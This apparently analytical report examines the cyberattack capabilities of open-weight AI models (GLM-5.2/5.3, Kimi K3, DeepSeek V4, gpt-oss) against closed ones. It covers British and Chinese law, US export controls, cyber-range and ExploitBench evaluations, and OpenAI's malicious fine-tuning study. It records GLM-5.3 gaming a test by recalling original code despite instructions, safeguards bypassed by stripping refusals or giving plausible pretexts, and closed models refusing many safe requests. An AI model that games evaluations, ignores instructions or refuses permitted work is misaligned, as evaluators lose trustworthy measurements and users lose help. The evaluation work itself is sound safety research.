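Security researchers protested that the control on technology could make it an offence to describe a flaw to a foreign software maker. The US government proposed its version in 2015 and dropped it after heavy criticism. In 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. American controls took effect in 2022, with an exception that lets companies export most of these items to most destinations without a licence. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter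 knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

A model that writes exploits does "generate" intrusion software in the ordinary sense of the word. But a general-purpose model is not specially designed to do so, because its developer built it to handle software and language of every kind. A version retrained specifically to produce exploits might qualify. GLM-5.3 falls between the two, since further training made it much better at exploitation but left it a general model. That question would probably not need to be settled for GLM-5.3, because the Wassenaar lists exclude software that is available without restrictions on passing it on, which includes weights under an MIT licence, and Z.ai is based in a country outside the arrangement.

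Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, whether handling a hacking tool is a crime depends on what the person intended or believed. Section 3A, in force since 2008, makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone use it to commit or assist a hacking offence. It is also an offence to supply an article believing it is likely to be used in that way, or to obtain one for such a purpose. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. "Article" includes any program or data held in electronic form, so a British court wouldn't have to decide whether weights are code or data.

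A laboratory that releases a general-purpose model doesn't normally intend anyone to commit crimes with it, but somebody who removed a model's refusals and advertised the result to criminals would be in a different position. The offence based on belief is harder to apply. A developer whose tests show that a model is good at exploitation, and who sees hundreds of thousands of downloads, can hardly believe that every user is honest. If "likely to be used" meant likely to be used by at least one person, the developer would be guilty, but so would the suppliers of most network security testing tools. Guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service suggests a narrower reading. It tells prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether the article was created solely for committing offences, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and whether it has a substantial user base. All three factors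 weigh against a prosecution over a general-purpose model.

Section 3A has no exemption for publication, so a person can't escape it by giving a tool to everyone at once. Because the offence depends on what the supplier actually believed, a developer who tests a model carefully and publishes alarming results creates evidence against itself that a less careful developer would not create.

### Export controls on weights

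In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the first US rule on model weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. The rule put those weights in a new control list category, 4E091, which covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces that threshold to a 2023 executive order. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that published weights were exempt. The rule also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, so each strong open release would have freed some closed models from control.

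Companies never had to comply with the rule. Its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule has not been formally rescinded, although lawyers often describe it that way. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from the auditing office of the US Congress, found in May 2026 that the announcement was not a final action and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier confirmed in its mid-2026 review that BIS had not formally withdrawn the rule and was not enforcing it.

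The next US measure concerned access to models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before exporting its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any country, or releasing them to any foreign person anywhere. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* quotes the letter, in which Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States too, because US rules treat releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

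The two sides disagreed about the facts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the bypass narrow and said it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known and all of which other public models could also find. For the government's side, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, who likened what the bypass enabled to a cyber weapon and blamed Anthropic for refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

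Lawyers focused on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user of Fable sees an answer but never the weights, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has released the model to that user. Lutnick had also justified a restriction on foreigners from every country with a provision about military intelligence that covers only a defined set of countries.

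The government could reply that access to a model reveals a good deal about it, because a rival can collect the model's answers and train another model on them. According to the Harvard Law Review, the export rules contain a counterexample. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code.

Under that exclusion, letting a foreign employee in California copy weights might not count as an export if weights are like object code, as the comparison with compiled programs suggests. Sending them abroad would still count. The government would do better to call weights technology, as Rozenshtein does. He considers them the clearest fit for export control because they are the item itself. He also notes that a control on a closed model's weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign staff, not ordinary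 users, who never receive the weights.

No court resolved any of this. On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion, a legal technology company that had sued over the order, then dropped its case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

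The order covered two closed models and no open-weight ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter. Lawfare describes the timing as deliberate, since the company could promise customers a model that no government could switch off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that export controls only work on something kept in one place, but accepts that they can buy time.

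China has proposed almost the reverse of the June order. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes two levels of control, a ban and a licence requirement. The ban would cover AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for technology that helps find vulnerabilities, and for the weights, source code and architecture of any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a programming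 interface, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would count as an export.

China's proposed export control list would exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the commerce ministry promises automatic licensing for new open-source releases, under which exports could go ahead once a company registers them. The list is not yet in force. Comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described it as a proposal on 3 December. Only the duty to register exports in advance has applied since October.

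### Publication as a way out of control

Under both the American and Chinese rules on weights, publishing an item can remove it from control. The American rule of 2025 would have required a developer to get a licence to send advanced weights to a single customer in most countries, but not to post them for the whole world. In China, Kimi K3 is well above the proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters but would be exempt because anyone can already download it. According to Akin, the exemption covers every AI entry in the draft, including the banned technology for malicious code.

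Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives a sensible reason for the exemptions: controlling information that is already widely available would be futile and would hamper research. The idea of added risk supports exempting weights that are already public, because a licence requirement can't take them away from attackers who have them. But it doesn't support exempting the decision to publish, which is when the added risk arises. Export law developed largely to keep secrets from particular foreign governments, and rules that depend on a foreign recipient are hard to apply to open weights, where the concern is that everyone gets them.

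China's draft partly addresses this, since a company must at least register a new release. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly, before the list becomes final. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open-source releases within a week, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. But *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Ding and Anderson, reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. The draft may have discouraged some risky releases even though its text favours publication.

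A government could also narrow the exemption, as American export rules already do for some gun files. Since 2020, a file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine to make a firearm has remained under export control even when someone posts it on the internet. Published weights are ready to load in much the same sense, so BIS could write a similar exception for models above some level of hacking skill. That exception would not bind developers such as Z.ai. In the United States, developers would need a licence to publish, which is the kind of advance permission that the *Bernstein* panel found unconstitutional, and a court would then have to decide whether weights are speech.

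## Skill tests and simulated networks

Any rule that applied only to models above some level of hacking skill would need a way to measure that skill. Government institutes and security companies already measure it, mainly by giving a model many separate problems or by placing it in a simulated computer network and recording how far it gets. Between July and November 2026, they tested several of the leading open-weight models, usually alongside closed ones, and some testers reported how many months the open-weight models lagged behind the closed ones.

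### Separate tasks and connected attacks

A skill test gives the model a narrow goal that software can check. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the tester hides a string of characters behind a security weakness, and the model passes if it reports the string. The tester supplies tools and a limited number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each test starts afresh, so failing one doesn't affect the next, and a large set of tests can cover many skills.

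AISI has 96 such tasks and grades them by the experience a person would need. Of the 70 it used to compare open and closed models, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years of experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, breaking cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does).

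ExploitBench tests only whether a model can exploit known vulnerabilities. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses it and describes the procedure in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then checks for 16 capabilities, ranging from making the faulty code run to arbitrary code execution, in which V8 carries out whatever instructions the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of these capabilities that the model achieves across all 41 tasks. Because the model starts with the patch, like an attacker during the patch gap, a high score is not evidence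 that it can find zero-days.

A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its designers arranged the vulnerabilities into a 32-step path, and the model starts with a foothold in the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the path. The score is the number of steps the model completes within 100 million tokens.

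A small gain in reliability can produce a large jump in range results because the chance of failure accumulates over a long sequence of steps. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no retries would finish all 32 steps in only 19% of runs (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. Real models do retry, so this arithmetic exaggerates the difficulty.

Range scores therefore reflect both hacking skill and the ability to keep a long plan on track. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell from the step count which of the two it lacked. The count also doesn't measure damage, since a model that completes 11 of 32 steps may not yet have reached anything worth stealing.

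Range results are also harder for outsiders to check. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentCyberRange* that public benchmarks measure isolated skills, and that few researchers have access to open, repeatable ranges with many machines.

### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at cyberattack skills. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered most likely to be the strongest open-weight models when they were released. Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 separate tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each also had ten runs on The Last Ones. AISI then looked for the closed models with the most similar results.

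| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Range | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, so its overall score didn't come only from easy tasks. But the expert level has only eight tasks, so each counts for 12.5 percentage points of that level's score. AISI checked the comparison by running its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models.

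On the range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the separate tasks because it has fewer ranges than tasks, though it found broadly consistent results on its other ranges.

AISI's headline estimate is that open-weight models lag the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months. That estimate fits both of GLM-5.2's results but only one of DeepSeek V4-Pro's. V4-Pro got less far on the cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the closed frontier in cyber skill, so V4-Pro's lag there must be longer than seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the two intervals overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

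The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On separate tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI rented the open models from other suppliers, so its own bills may have differed. An attacker with $85 could buy one run with Opus 4.5 or about seventy with V4-Pro. Extra runs make up for random failures, but they don't help with a step that the model never completes.

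### Reading a lag in months

An evaluator can estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the earliest closed model that scored about as well and comparing the two release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the lag between them is four months. The evaluator can also draw a trend line through the scores of successive closed models and measure the lag from the date when the line passed the open model's score.

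Both methods depend on choices that can shift the answer by weeks or months. Closed models come out at irregular intervals, so the closed model that best matches an open one may still be somewhat stronger or weaker. The evaluator must also decide what counts as a release. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before anyone could download it, and Anthropic has never made Mythos Preview generally available.

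An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI's July assessment agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. But between February and June, Anthropic and OpenAI had released much stronger models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's current level. It doesn't predict how long open models will take to reach the current frontier, and AISI warned that its figure didn't indicate whether they would repeat the jump that closed models made in April.

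### CAISI's index

CAISI wants to compare models that didn't all take the same tests, some of them released years apart. A plain average won't do, because a model that took only hard tests would look worse than one that took only easy ones. CAISI instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives every model a capability level θ and every task a difficulty level δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

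*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

When θ and δ are equal, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a grid of each model's results on each task. It then scales them so that a 400-point difference changes the odds of success by a factor of ten, as in chess ratings.

| Model's level minus task's difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
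| −400 points | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| +100 points | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| +400 points | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Tasks of different difficulty can then contribute to one scale. If an older model solved half of an easy set and a newer one solved half of a hard set, the fit estimates how much harder the second set was from the results of models that attempted both, and rates the newer model higher by that amount. Among models that attempted exactly the same tasks, the one that solved more gets the higher rating, however difficult the tasks it solved were. The method can also estimate missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in one set and estimated its score on the whole set at 32%.

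A single number for each model works well only if cyber skill is roughly one ability, and CAISI's own results give some reason to doubt that it is. The second cyber test in its July assessment was a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag set |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
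| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview at the challenges but much worse at building exploits, so their order in an index depends partly on which tests CAISI included. GLM-5.2 came last on both, so the choice of tests affects its rank less.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on rented servers, as an attacker could. It switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, but left every model's trained refusals in place. Those refusals made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit work. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. CAISI regards results like these as a lower bound on misuse, because someone with the weights can remove the refusals.

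The estimated lag also depends on which skills are tested. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general capability, but its estimated lag on AISI's separate cyber tasks was five months.

### Kimi K3 on both kinds of test

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment a week later, before the weights were available. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well short of the best closed models. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, without achieving arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

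Kimi K3 came closer to completing an attack on the range, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the range, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

The best closed models had scored lower only a few months earlier. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 finished the same range twice in ten attempts in AISI's spring evaluation. Its success rate on AISI's hardest standalone tasks was 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's single completion came within months of the first completions by closed models, but one success in ten attempts is too few to estimate its reliability closely. If its true success rate were 5%, it would still finish at least once in ten attempts about 40% of the time.

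UK AISI / CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own when someone directed it to and gave it initial access. However, the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and its designers had made sure the attack could be completed. The model was also not penalized for setting off alarms. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a March 2026 finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A noisy model could do as well as a stealthy one in this test, but a company monitoring its network might stop it after the first few steps.

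Woodward and Rogoyski add that Kimi K3's rating on the combined index has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. They also note that the testers had disabled the closed models' outer safeguards. That is the right way to compare ability, but most attackers can't use a closed model without those safeguards.

### GLM-5.3 and the effect of settings

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI estimated the lag at about four months, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

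In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated a longer lag, placing GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's own cyber index. The difference of two or three months from CAISI's estimate matters because closed models jumped in ability in April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. CAISI's four-month lag, counted back from August, implies that an open-weight model had roughly caught up with that jump. Barry's estimate implies that open-weight models were still at the level of January or February, before the jump.

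Japan's AI Safety Institute, a separate body from AISI, found how much a score can depend on the tester's settings. On 2 October 2026, after comparing GLM-5.2 with two Claude models on ExploitBench, it reported that advanced exploit-building ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran GLM-5.3 through the same 41 tasks, once each, with up to 300 exchanges per task. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

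The records showed that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it might have built in them earned no points. The institute changed three settings in the harness. Two controlled whether the model was given its earlier reasoning at each new step, and the third explicitly set its reasoning mode to on. In the second run, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, nearly fourteen times its first score, and GLM-5.2 rose slightly to 3.37. Because the testers had changed all three settings at once, they couldn't tell which of them had made the difference.

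GLM-5.3 now scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which had 5.22 points. GLM-5.3 reached the top grade, control over what the program executes, in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task, and took 74.5 hours.

Several sets of ExploitBench results now exist, so it is possible to see how far they agree.

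| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | | 38.1% |
| UK AISI / CAISI, July | 24% | | |
| Japan's institute, original settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | |
| CAISI, September (best of three tries) | | About 61% | |

GLM-5.2's scores on the same tasks ranged from 17.5% to 24%, a spread almost as large as Kimi K3's eight-point lead over it. Comparisons within one test are therefore more reliable than comparisons between tests. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI let the model try each task three times and kept the best result. Even so, GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 in every test with working settings, which is consistent with Z.ai's claim.

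The Japanese result is also relevant to AISI's July study, which made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. AISI thought its results slightly underestimated them. It would probably have noticed a failure as large as the one in Japan's first run, since GLM-5.2 did well in its tests. But an attacker who keeps a model for months can adjust its harness, give it better tools and retrain it, none of which a short evaluation covers. Japan's institute likewise concluded that failing to observe an ability under one set of conditions doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks it.

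Its other warnings are reasons the results may overstate the risk. The exploits worked against V8 on its own, without the barriers that a real browser puts between V8 and the rest of the computer. And because the vulnerabilities were already public, GLM-5.3's training data might have included analyses of them, or even finished exploits.

### Irregular's scenarios and remembered code

The security company Irregular uses both designs, along with a third in which models do open-ended research on real targets. Its multi-stage test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to choose a route of attack, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it.

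GLM-5.2's results show that performance on separate tasks is a poor guide to performance on multi-stage scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model's technical depth on short tasks was comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but that it solved none of the multi-stage scenarios, where those closed models did better. It often managed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on it. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a multi-stage scenario. According to Irregular, Kimi K3 kept better track of its progress and recovered from errors more often. Neither model solved any of the open-ended research problems.

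In October 2026, Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved from one application to internal services, coordinated actions on several machines and extracted the target data. "At least once" is a generous standard because a scenario the model rarely completes counts the same as one it completes every time.

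Irregular had seen the same progression earlier in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Kimi K3 came out seven months later, so its lag, measured by the first solved scenario, was close to the one AISI had found for GLM-5.2 on its range.

Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find vulnerabilities that the testers had added to open-source programs. This part of its report casts the most doubt on the model's scores, because Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered copy and notice what has changed. This would not reveal a flaw that was already in the original, and most searches for zero-days are for flaws of that kind.

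The four-fifths figure doesn't measure how many successes the model owed to memory, because the recalled code gave it an early clue in some runs but only supported a conclusion it had already reached in others. The figure comes from the vulnerability-finding test, not the 13 attack scenarios. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem inflates scores for both open and closed models, but nobody has measured whether it inflates them equally. Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't solve the problem, because the code is already in the weights.

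By the end of 2026 the best closed models had almost reached the maximum score on this kind of test. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular, according to The Straits Times, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports a result of twelve out of twelve. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so these scores can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's three out of thirteen, but the choice of scenarios alone can't explain so large a difference. Once a model completes every scenario, the test can't measure how much better its successor is. The measured lag between open and closed models would therefore shrink as open models approached the maximum score, even if closed models were pulling further ahead.

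### What a model will do for an ordinary user

AISI and CAISI measured closed models with their outer safeguards off. The risk that an open-weight release adds also depends on what an attacker with an ordinary account could get from those models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested that in November 2026 by leaving the safeguards on.

The study uses 430 tasks based on known vulnerabilities and challenges, each split into three requests. The first asks the model to find and explain a flaw. The second asks for a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, and the third asks for a working exploit. Security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that would take less work to misuse. The study counts explanations as safe, along with proofs of concept rated 1 or 2, and everything else as risky.

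To check the ratings, Saebo and colleagues gave two open-weight models finished proofs of concept and asked them to develop exploits. With proofs rated 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 without them. With proofs rated 1, neither model succeeded on any task. The boundary between safe and risky is still partly a matter of opinion, since two experts rating the same item placed it on the same side 82% of the time.

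Seven closed and three open-weight models then received all 1,290 requests. Five of the closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, even harmless ones, and so refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The open-weight models refused very few requests. GLM-5.3 refused none, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five, and MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, refused ten.

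Saebo and colleagues could check the results automatically for 401 of the requests. They compared the model's description of a flaw with a hidden answer key, and ran proofs of concept and exploits against both a vulnerable and a repaired copy of the program. With refusals counted as failures, the open-weight models succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests. Two closed models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 41% and 22%, and the five that refused every risky request scored zero.

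This ranking partly reflects safeguards, so it doesn't show that open-weight models had become more skilful than closed ones. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 78% of the safe requests it accepted, but scored zero on risky ones because its safeguards stopped it from trying. Of the closed models' recorded refusals, 99.5% came from the supplier's filters or an automatic switch to another model, and only a handful came from the models themselves. An open-weight model has these external safeguards only if a company hosting it adds them. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from its host's filters.

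Attackers may still get something useful from a closed model that scores zero, because the study made no determined attempt to defeat the safeguards. Giving a plausible reason for risky requests cut GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate from 54.5% to as little as 20.8% on a smaller set of tasks. In twelve cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working result in its files before the refusal.

GLM-5.3 is more useful than a leading closed model to an attacker who can't get past the closed model's safeguards, however many months it lags, because the closed model declines to help. It adds much less for an attacker who has unrestricted access to the closed model. The published lags describe ability with the outer safeguards removed, so they fit the attacker with unrestricted access better.

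## Tests by developers before release

CAISI and Japan's institute tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them. A developer can test a model before deciding whether to release its weights. Because the developer can't recall the weights later, it needs to know what the model could do after others modify it, as well as what it does as released.

### Refusals and the released version

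Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently their models refuse dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that these refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will alter. Other people can cheaply remove trained refusals from published weights, so an assessment that counts refusals as protection covers only users who leave the model unmodified, and they are not the main worry.

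When a model refuses to answer test questions, its score can greatly understate its ability. Wallace and four fellow researchers at OpenAI studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models, before its release in August 2025. The model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. After further training, which also removed the refusals, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, had urged OpenAI to report failures due to refusal separately from failures due to lack of ability.

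There was no such gap in the cyberattack tests, because gpt-oss-120b never refused a task, even before anyone altered it.

Refusal tests are useful to companies that host a model for customers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to talk it out of its refusals better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are, so the result shouldn't lower estimates of what an attacker with a private copy can do.

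### OpenAI's worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could and then tested it, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an adversary who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect suitable examples, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. At the price Nathan Lambert used, about $10,000 a day for a hundred Nvidia accelerators, a million dollars pays for a hundred days.

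For cyberattacks, the researchers trained the model further on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. The model could run commands on a computer and browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. They saved the professional-level challenges for the final test, which also included five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty.

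According to OpenAI's model card, testers ran each challenge 16 times and used the results to estimate the chance that at least one of 12 attempts would succeed. This measure is generous because a model that succeeded in 10% of independent attempts would have a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 (1 − 0.9^12 ≈ 0.72).

The retrained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the improvement was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below OpenAI o3, a closed model the company had already released. The researchers also tried other kinds of training and a harness that had the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

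Without hints, every model scored 0% on the cyber ranges, which test whether a model can complete an attack on a simulated network. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI report that the models had some success when given a rough plan, but OpenAI's model card reports no success even with hints. The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the model card used the release version, which may explain the difference.

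Training on hacking challenges helped little. In biology, most of the gain had come from removing refusals and from better use of the web, but neither mattered here. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work on long tasks with tools, so the researchers weren't surprised that further training on security challenges added little.

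An attacker can also keep trying. To estimate how far persistence would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of professional challenges solved after k attempts:

*share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They thought this might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching published source code for flaws, but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Someone who runs the weights on private hardware faces no usage limits or bans, so the search of source code deserves more attention than the attack on a live system.

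### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, classes a capability as High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. The case for release that can be drawn from the study is that OpenAI's own researchers, with better methods than most attackers have, couldn't raise gpt-oss's cyberattack capability above that of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be well below High. An adversary with the assumed budget would therefore be unlikely to bring gpt-oss up to High either. The ranges supported this conclusion independently of o3, since a model that can't complete an easy simulated attack lacks skills it would need to carry out a real one alone.

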